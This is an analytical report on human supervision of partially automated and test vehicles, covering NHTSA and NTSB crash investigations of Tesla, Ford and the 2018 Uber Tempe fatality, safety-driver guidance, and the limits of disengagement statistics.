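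In January 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked on a motorway in Culver City, California. The crash closely resembled the Volvo experiment. The vehicle ahead changed lanes 3 to 4 seconds before the impact, and the Tesla then accelerated towards the fire engine. It gave a collision warning about half a second before the impact, too late for practically anyone to respond.

Investigators chose these two crashes because they were serious or instructive, so they can't show how common such crashes are. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later looked for a pattern in 956 reported crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside about half, for example because the other driver was at fault or the data were too poor. In 211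 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives details for 143 of the frontal crashes. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
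| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes (54%). In Gold's simulator study, distracted drivers who had 5 seconds to take over braked about 2 seconds after the takeover request. In the 135 Tesla crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

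NHTSA did not report how many of these drivers had a warning. Fortune (2022) described an earlier stage of the investigation, which focused on crashes with emergency vehicles. Drivers should have been able to see the scene for about 8 seconds, but Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average, which is too late to work as a takeover request.

The 54% figure is a share of crashes. It can't be used to calculate the chance that an Autopilot driver misses a hazard, because the data leave out drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time. There is also no equivalent figure for people driving manually, who also run into things they could have seen. A lorry may also be visible for some time before it is obvious that it is stationary.

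NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of crashes through mobile data sent when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. NHTSA based its finding of a safety defect on the circumstances of the crashes and a comparison with other manufacturers' systems. It considered Tesla an outlier because Autopilot did a lot of the driving while doing little to keep the driver involved.

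In another 111 crashes, the driver probably did not notice that Autopilot had stopped steering. Turning the steering wheel could switch off Autopilot's steering but leave its speed control on, so the car kept going with nobody steering. Even a driver who is watching the road can wrongly believe that Autopilot is still steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely, and 43 happened within 5 seconds of Autopilot's steering switching off.

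Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another, into whether the recall had worked.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also drives on city streets but is still Level 2. NHTSA put 75 crashes involving the system's test version in a separate category. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how the system copes with glare, fog and dust after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation into reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic rules. Both investigations also started from reported incidents rather than a known number of miles or hazards. They are relevant because the MIT evidence comes from an older system that needed help every few miles, and owners whose cars need help much less often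 get less practice at noticing when to intervene.

### Two Fords and two stationary cars

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways and uses a camera to check that they are looking at the road. Two cars using it crashed within nine days in early 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes in unusual detail what the drivers were doing.

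In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 75 mph at night hit a car stopped in the middle lane and killed its driver. A car ahead of the Ford had just swerved out of the way. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which showed navigation directions. He looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his three glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds.

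Alerts prompted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The car issued them because of where he was looking, not because of the stopped car ahead. The unit that should have recorded any collision warning saved no data, and he did not remember one. The automatic emergency brakes did not activate. Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, to avoid braking for signs and bridges by mistake.

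BlueCruise alerts a driver who looks away from the road for 5 seconds straight, but a glance back as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. This driver would be watching the road 4% of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres between glances. In the seconds before the San Antonio crash, the monitoring system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

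The Philadelphia crash a week later is weaker evidence about supervision because the driver was impaired by alcohol. She was also driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and was probably using her phone. Her car hit two stationary vehicles and killed two people. Neither she nor the car braked. The NTSB found that the monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight, so she could have used one without getting an alert. It also concluded that at 45 mph, the collision systems would have been more likely to warn her earlier or reduce the impact.

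The NTSB named overreliance on automation as a cause of both crashes. It judged that the conditions probably exceeded what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, which left the driver as the only safeguard. Two crashes can't show how often this happens, and even the number of BlueCruise crashes is uncertain. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called.

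### How vigilant owners can still miss hazards

MIT researchers found owners vigilant, while NHTSA found drivers running into things they could have seen for 10 seconds. Both findings can be true, because failures far too rare to show up among a few dozen owners can still cause many crashes in a large fleet.

An example with an invented mileage and miss rate shows that both findings can be true. If 2 million cars each drove 3,000 miles a year on Autopilot and met a tricky situation every 9 miles, as in the MIT data, they would meet about 670 million a year. If drivers missed only one in 10 million of these and crashed, there would be about 67 crashes a year. The MIT owners met roughly 12,000 tricky situations, so at that rate there would be about a 1 in 800 chance of even one such crash in their data.

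Owners who correct Autopilot every few miles are also in a different situation from Victor's drivers. They expect to be needed, and often have an early clue, such as a faded lane marking or a car merging ahead. Victor's drivers had seen half an hour of nearly perfect driving before an obstacle appeared from behind another car, which is closer to the rare signals that people miss in vigilance experiments. The 28% figure therefore applies to a sudden and unusual hazard after smooth driving, not to every correction a driver has to make.

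The IIHS results also show that people's behavior changes as they use a system. An owner who supervises well in the first week may not do so after a month, and averaging over both periods would hide the change. None of these studies measured the share of dangerous system errors that ordinary owners catch in time.

### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

Many Level 2 cars check the driver by sensing small forces on the steering wheel, which are poor evidence of attention. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's requirements for engagement, and Fortune reported that drivers had their hands on the wheel in many of the emergency-vehicle crashes. The sensor can also fail to detect a hand on the wheel. In the IIHS study of 14 Tesla drivers, about half the warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough.

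The check for hands on the wheel does catch some lapses. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, an interview study, one Tesla owner described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car beeped and switched the system off. Another owner found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. If owners switch it off without noticing, a check meant to keep them involved could contribute to crashes like the 111 in which nobody was steering.

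A camera measures attention more directly, and the Volvo experiments suggest that reminders based on gaze can work. In those experiments, a researcher watching the video stood in for a good camera system. With the reminders and better instructions, the share of glances away from the road lasting over 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0% for the typical driver, and no glances lasted over 8 seconds. But some of the improvement may have come from the instructions, and more than a quarter of these drivers still crashed.

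Cameras therefore seem better than steering-wheel sensors at keeping drivers' eyes on the road, but the evidence that they prevent crashes is much weaker. A fair test would randomly assign drivers of the same car to one of the two systems and count how many in each group missed a planted hazard. If 28% missed it with one system and half as many with the other, researchers would need about 130 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hands-on-wheel comparison in the Volvo experiment had 30 in each group.

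How the manufacturer programs the camera may matter as much as having one. A system that added up the San Antonio driver's glances over the previous half-minute, instead of restarting its count each time he looked at the road, could have detected that he was hardly watching it. The NTSB recommended that Ford make this change and program the system to detect a phone in the driver's line of sight. It also asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. These changes would not help when a driver sees the obstacle but waits for the car to brake.

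## The 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber paid the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes, whereas the Tesla and Ford drivers in other crashes were using a convenience feature. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's record of what its software detected and planned with camera footage of where Vasquez was looking.

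### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling in the right-hand lane at about the 45 mph speed limit. Herzberg started crossing from the central reservation on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. Street lamps lit the road.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
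| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg 107 metres ahead: "vehicle" | |
| 5.2 | "Unknown object", standing still | |
| 4.2 | "Vehicle", standing still | |
| 3.9 | "Vehicle", driving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle", standing still | |
| 2.5 | "Bicycle", riding along the next lane | |
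| 1.5 | "Unknown object", standing still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" in the car's path: emergency. Suppresses braking, gives no alert | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Stops suppressing braking, sounds an alert, plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, which switches the software off |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

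The car slowed from 45 to 39 mph before the impact mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software mispredicted her path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software first assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and then gave it a goal typical of that class, such as driving along its lane. It predicted the object's path by combining this goal with the object's tracking history, the series of positions already recorded.

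The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, each time treating her as a new object that had not yet moved. When her class stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car. It assigned no goal to an "unknown object" and so treated it as stationary. A simple record of her positions would have shown her moving steadily across the road.

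The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted that she would cross the road even if it had. It gave pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it continuously classed them as a pedestrian.

Uber had also limited the software's emergency braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for 1 second, during which it checked the hazard again and the operator could take over. Uber added this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

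IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* wrongly states that the car alerted the operator at the start of the delay. According to the NTSB, the car did so only at the end, and only if braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the car slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert in Tempe therefore sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg.

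The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected the emergency. On that road the Volvo could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, so full braking then might have prevented the collision or left only a slow impact. Uber's braking limits would have increased the stopping distance to about 40 metres. With those limits in place, the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more even without the 1-second delay.

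### Where the operator was looking

Vasquez looked down for about 5 seconds, during which the car travelled roughly 100 metres. She had looked down repeatedly throughout the trip. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the NTSB found that she spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In about the last 3 minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during the first lap.

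The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was looking at her personal phone. Cabin video shows her taking out a phone before the drive and putting it in the bottom of the console. Her account streamed a television show from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. The phone was outside the camera's view during the drive, so the conclusion depends on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records.

Vasquez, however, told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged the car's behaviour, but the tablet recorded no input from her at the time. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), a radio news report, gives her lawyers' later account that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, her job distracted her, which would make her less to blame. Either way,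 the video shows that she was not watching the road.

The safety driver began to steer about 1 second after she looked up, about as fast as the drivers in Gold's simulator who had been driving manually all along. She was almost certainly responding to Herzberg rather than to the alert, because she turned the wheel only 0.18 seconds after the alert, sooner than people can respond to a sound.

### The alert she answered

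The car had successfully alerted Vasquez earlier in the trip. According to the NTSB, the system signalled that it was disengaging 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash. She took manual control 3 seconds later, logged the event on the tablet, and switched the automation back on after another 10 seconds. Her 3-second response time was close to the average in takeover experiments.

The same person, in the same car, responded to an alert within 3 seconds and then missed a silent failure that lasted longer than that. The show was streaming both times. Because only one driver was involved, differences in training, experience or character between drivers can't explain the contrast.

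The comparison is limited because the NTSB does not report where Vasquez was looking when the earlier alert sounded. If she was watching the road, her 3-second response is weak evidence of how fast she could recover from looking at a phone. No emergency followed the earlier alert, either. The crash shows that someone who answers alerts promptly can miss a silent failure on the same trip, but a single crash can't show how often this happens. Investigators had no reason to study the trips on which Uber's operators caught the car's errors in time.

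An alert at the moment the software recognised the emergency would probably not have saved Herzberg. To stop short of her, Vasquez would have had to start braking as hard as possible at least 1.1 seconds before impact. If Vasquez had again needed 3 seconds to respond, the alert would have had to sound about 4 seconds before impact. At that point, the software had classed Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path, so there were no grounds for an alert.

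### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The range depends on when the operator could first have been expected to see her. When the radar detected her, the car was finishing a bend, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lanes. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and 243 feet (74 metres) before impact.

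The police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on this road, or about 9.03 m/s². From 44 mph, which is 19.67 m/s, it could therefore have stopped in about 70 feet:

stopping distance = 19.67² / (2 × 9.03) ≈ 21.4 m

time left before braking = (74.1 − 21.4) / 19.67 ≈ 2.7 s

The NTSB gives a stricter limit of 1.9 seconds after entering the straight. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time to impact. That calculation exactly matches its other limit, 3.5 seconds after the radar detection, and comes within a tenth of a second of the 1.9 seconds. But a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time, so subtracting the whole stopping time leaves about 20 metres of road unused.

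A driver who brakes as hard as the car allows could start braking about 0.8 seconds later than the NTSB's 1.9-second limit, but many drivers don't brake that hard. Under firm braking of 6 m/s², the car would need 32 metres to stop and the driver would have 2.1 seconds before having to brake, so the limit is reasonable for an ordinary driver.

A driver could have avoided hitting Herzberg without stopping completely. The damage was slightly to the passenger side of the car's centre, which suggests that she had already crossed more than half of its width. If the car had slowed and arrived a little later, she might have been clear of it.

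Drivers who are already steering and controlling their speed usually respond in much less than 2 seconds, but supervisors also have to realise that the car will not respond by itself. In the Volvo test-track experiment, at almost the same speed, 28% of the supervising drivers hit the obstacle. A person is more alarming than a garbage bag, and Herzberg was in view for about a second longer than the test obstacle. But it was night, and Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, which encourages waiting. I think the NTSB was right to say only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

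All of these estimates assume that an operator could see Herzberg from at least 74 metres away. The car's video shows her only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found that people could see much better there than the video suggests. If she had been visible only when the video shows her, an operator would have had only about 0.8 seconds to begin full braking, which is too little for almost anyone. Four days after the crash, a police officer in the same car spotted a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, so an operator at 45 mph would probably have noticed Herzberg later, but 74 metres is less than half the distance at which the officer saw the colleague.

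### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The NTSB reports that the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave Herzberg time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

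These results may be optimistic because Volvo was evaluating its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. They also seem better than the system's stated limits, which were detecting pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and slowing the car by up to 28 mph. The Uber was travelling at almost 44 mph when the brakes would have come on, and a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 16 mph. Avoiding the crash in 17 of 20 variations also does not mean an 85% chance of avoiding it, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements and did not weight them by likelihood.

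Independent evidence still suggests the system would have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The warning alone would probably have come too late. It would have given Vasquez about 1.4 seconds before she had to brake fully, which is less time than the distracted drivers in Gold's simulator took to respond. Most of the benefit would have come from the automatic braking. Uber had switched off the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge recommended for fast failures and relied on the operator instead.

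### One operator and unwatched cameras

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one person, and that the change let the company run more cars.

Vasquez began working alone in October 2017, about five months before the crash. The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do, including looking away to use the tablet, and left no one else to spot a hazard. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably also have discouraged an operator from watching television.

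Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and said that managers checked the video at random, but it admitted that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss operators for using a phone while driving.

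Uber knew before the crash that some operators used their phones, because its checks had found the 18 violations. It isn't possible to work out how common phone use was, because Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation. The 18 could have come from 20 checks or 2,000.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez. She had completed the test route 73 times with the automation on, a total of about 820 miles. She had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which are weak evidence of how well she watched the road.

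Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, as Herzberg was doing when she was killed. Its operators regularly encountered such pedestrians, and it trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. The software could not anticipate these crossings, so Uber relied on its operators to deal with them.

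### The official cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It named three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it considered a consequence of the company's "inadequate safety culture":

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
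- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
- "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

It also named two contributing factors outside the company:

- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing"

Tests found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that strongly indicates impairment. Signs prohibited crossing where she did, although a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. The city later replaced it with rocks. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars. The state had set up an oversight committee in 2015, but IEEE Spectrum reports that it met only twice.

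The NTSB's separate findings cover the software's errors, the suppressed braking and the disabled Volvo system as risks that Uber did not manage adequately, but its statement of cause does not specifically mention them. The NTSB expected a prototype to make mistakes, so it treated the safety driver's failure to catch them as the main cause. But it also concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. By that reasoning, the decision to rely on one person could just as well have been the main cause.

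The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency may explain why using a phone seemed safe to her, but she may instead have been breaking a rule that she did not expect anyone to enforce. The show began streaming about 3 minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that trip did not lead her to start it.

Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, argued in a statement attached to the report that Uber had also grown complacent and had removed the second operator partly because its tests were going so well.

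### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over the failure. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. This differs from ordinary scapegoating, according to Elish, because the system's design puts the person in that position.

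One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators did have were misleading. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The faults had come to light slowly, and investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer.

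Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, using the NTSB's preliminary report. She notes that media attention soon turned to the operator, and that the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. She questions whether it was appropriate to give anyone the job of safety driver.

Her concept only partly fits the Tempe crash. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading information, but Vasquez had working brakes and would probably have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road. Vasquez had much more control over the outcome than they did, though she had no say in the decisions that made her the only safeguard, such as removing the second operator and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

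The case for blaming Vasquez is that she knew the rule and broke it for much of the trip. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and lack of training as factors. According to NHPR, the prosecutor said at her sentencing that she "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

The safety driver's lawyer argued that Uber made the crash inevitable by having her work alone. Uber also knew that some of its operators used phones, and its cameras could have shown how often. Vigilance research had long shown that people struggle to stay attentive during long periods of monitoring, so a company that relies on constant attention should expect some operators to fail.

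Settling the disagreement depends partly on what a typical Uber operator would have done. If almost all of them watched the road properly, Vasquez's conduct was unusual and she deserves more of the blame, but if many regularly looked away for several seconds, the job itself was unsafe. Uber could have found out by measuring how often other operators looked away in a random sample of its videos. The NTSB does not report such a comparison.

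Vasquez and Uber can also both be seriously at fault, because either could probably have prevented the death alone. An attentive operator would likely have stopped in time, and Volvo's automatic braking might have prevented the collision even if the operator was inattentive.

Uber's own rules required Vasquez to watch the road whatever the car's level of automation, because the system was still being tested. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which asks whether it is reasonable to expect an instant response from a backup driver, calls the car Level 3. That classification would favour Vasquez, because Level 3 drivers need not watch the road. The NTSB, however, describes the system as intended for Level 4.

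### The legal outcome

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with the company, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She returned the case for a decision about the operator and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had reached a settlement with Herzberg's family.

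Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

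The outcome matches the pattern Elish describes, because the operator was convicted and the company was never charged. It is weaker evidence that the blame was misplaced. Without Polk's reasons, it is impossible to tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that criminal law did not cover what it had done. And because the operator pleaded guilty, no trial tested the conflicting accounts of the phones or the argument that Uber shared the blame.

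### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and it closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with changes that the NTSB describes in detail:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
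| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely review video | Chime after several seconds of looking away, with a report to the supervisor |
| Longest time driving | 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off during automated driving | On |
| Tracking history | Lost when an object's class changes | Kept |
| People crossing away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
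| Emergency braking | Suppressed for 1 second, and never used just to soften an impact | Immediate, including to soften an impact |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber also set up an independent safety department and moved operator training into it. Within nine months, Uber solved the radar conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars. It also worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands would take priority.

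The lower speed may have been one of the most useful changes. Stopping distance increases with the square of speed, so a car that needs 21 metres to stop from 44 mph needs about 7 metres from 25 mph. Driving slowly also makes an unnecessary emergency stop less dangerous. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but this doesn't show that the software would have behaved as well at 45 mph.

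Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact, which would have prevented the crash. This is good evidence that Uber had corrected this error, but much weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual situations, because Uber already knew about this one when it made the changes.

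The chime and the second operator should make prolonged phone use much less likely, but they don't guarantee that an operator who is watching the road will brake in time. Drivers in the Volvo experiment crashed despite similar reminders. Automatic braking and a lower speed help even when the operator does nothing.

These changes applied only to Uber. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules, so other companies could still test there as Uber had.

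## Safety drivers since Tempe, and cars that no longer need a driver

In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a guide to choosing, training and watching safety drivers. The consortium is an industry group, and companies don't have to follow its advice. But SAE International set out to build the guide into its own recommendations, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, so the guide gives a fair picture of what a careful company is supposed to do.

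### Choosing and training safety drivers

AVSC (2019) makes the safety driver responsible only for keeping the car safe while the software drives. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years, have no serious traffic offences in the last three, and pass a drug test and a background check. Interviewers should look for people who are interested in new technology but not "naively confident" that it works.

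Trainees first practise ordinary driving and emergency manoeuvres on a closed course. They then learn what each sensor is good and bad at, so that they know when to distrust the car. Next, instructors introduce faults on the closed course that the software can't handle, and the trainee has to step in. Trainees must pass a written test and a driving test before they supervise a car in traffic, where experienced staff check their skills again.

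The guide also calls for managers to tell the crew before a trip what has changed in the software and what it still gets wrong. It bans the safety driver from using personal devices, eating or wearing headphones while the car is moving. The table lists the other main measures alongside the most closely related experimental evidence.

| Measure | What AVSC recommends | Nearest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
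| Second operator | At least two people in the car in early testing | None measured |
| Breaks | 15 minutes after every 2 hours | Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after a 30-minute break |
| Cameras | Live warnings, or regular review of the recordings | Reminders got Volvo's test drivers to watch the road more, but 28% still crashed |
| Fault drills | On closed courses, never on public roads | None measured |

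The evidence comes from people other than safety drivers, doing other tasks. AVSC describes procedures but gives no figures for how many more errors safety drivers catch by following them. According to AVSC, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the test-driver procedures of Argo AI, a self-driving developer, in 2021. Such an audit can establish that a company trains its drivers as it claims to, but not how well those drivers watch the road.

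### Long shifts and announced drills

AVSC says there is no definitive research on how long a safety driver's shift should be, and refers companies to the legal limits in other jobs, such as 8 or 9 hours of flying for pilots and 11 hours of driving for lorry drivers with cargo. These limits may be too generous for safety drivers, who mostly watch rather than steer all day as lorry drivers do. Two hours between breaks also seems long, since most of the decline in vigilance in experiments came within the first half-hour.

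The guide recognises that the safety driver's job gets harder as the software improves. It advises companies to consider how mature the software is when they set hours and breaks, but leaves the numbers to each company.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had a fatigue programme for its vehicle operators by 2020, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It has since published a framework that it says covers the prevention, monitoring and mitigation of fatigue in the people who test its cars. That description does not show whether the framework reduces fatigue.

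Fault drills could in principle measure the share of errors that safety drivers miss, which is the most important thing to know. But a driver on a closed course knows that something is about to go wrong, so a drill there tests whether she can handle a failure she expects. It is a poor test of whether she would notice one after three uneventful months on the road. Planting faults in real traffic would be a better test, but AVSC rules it out because someone might get hurt. A company also needs to run many drills, because even if its drivers caught every fault in 60 of them, they could still be missing 1 in 20 faults.

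### The case for trained supervision

The safety driver AVSC has in mind is quite different from the people who supervised badly in earlier experiments and crashes. Victor's Volvo employees had at most half an hour of training. Vasquez worked alone, for a company that rarely reviewed its camera footage. A safety driver who has practised on real faults, knows what the software got wrong last week and hears a chime when she looks away should do better than they did. She also stays in practice because early prototypes make plenty of mistakes.

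*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to identify crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 89 of them. The car had no driver in 64, which leaves 25 in which someone was supervising.

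IIHS had no mileage for the supervised cars, so it could not calculate their crash rate. But it is possible to work out how far they would have had to drive to match human drivers, who had 4.06 such crashes per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026):

25 crashes / 4.06 per million miles ≈ 6.2 million miles

Waymo's supervised cars probably crashed less often than ordinary drivers in those four years. This holds if they covered more than about 6 million miles, which is likely given how far the company had already driven by 2020. The comparison is rough because the figure for ordinary drivers comes from the four cities where Waymo ran driverless cars, and Waymo may have tested supervised cars elsewhere too.

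This is reasonable evidence that a company can test prototypes on public roads without posing more danger than ordinary cars do, but much weaker evidence that safety drivers are good at catching errors. Waymo's cars also crash rarely without a safety driver, so some of the supervised cars might have done nearly as well if the operator hadn't been paying attention. To find out what the operators contributed, Waymo would have to rerun each intervention in simulation to see whether the car would have crashed without it.

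### What intervention counts leave out

California requires companies to report "disengagements" of their test cars' automation, and people often use the counts to compare companies. Under the state's definition, which AVSC quotes, a disengagement happens when the automation switches off because of a detected failure, or when safe operation requires the test driver to "take immediate manual control".

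Either the car or the driver therefore has to notice the problem. If a prototype drifts towards a cyclist while its operator is looking at the dashboard, and the cyclist moves out of the way, there is nothing to report. Suppose that three fleets each report 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles:

| | Errors needing a takeover | Errors caught | Unnecessary takeovers | Disengagements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
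| Fleet A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fleet B | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fleet C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Fleet B has the worst software and the worst supervisors, who miss three errors in four, but it looks the same as the others in the reports. A falling disengagement count is just as ambiguous, since operators may be missing more errors or waiting longer before they step in. AVSC avoids the word "disengagement" because people also use it when a driver switches the automation off for a rest break or at the end of a test.

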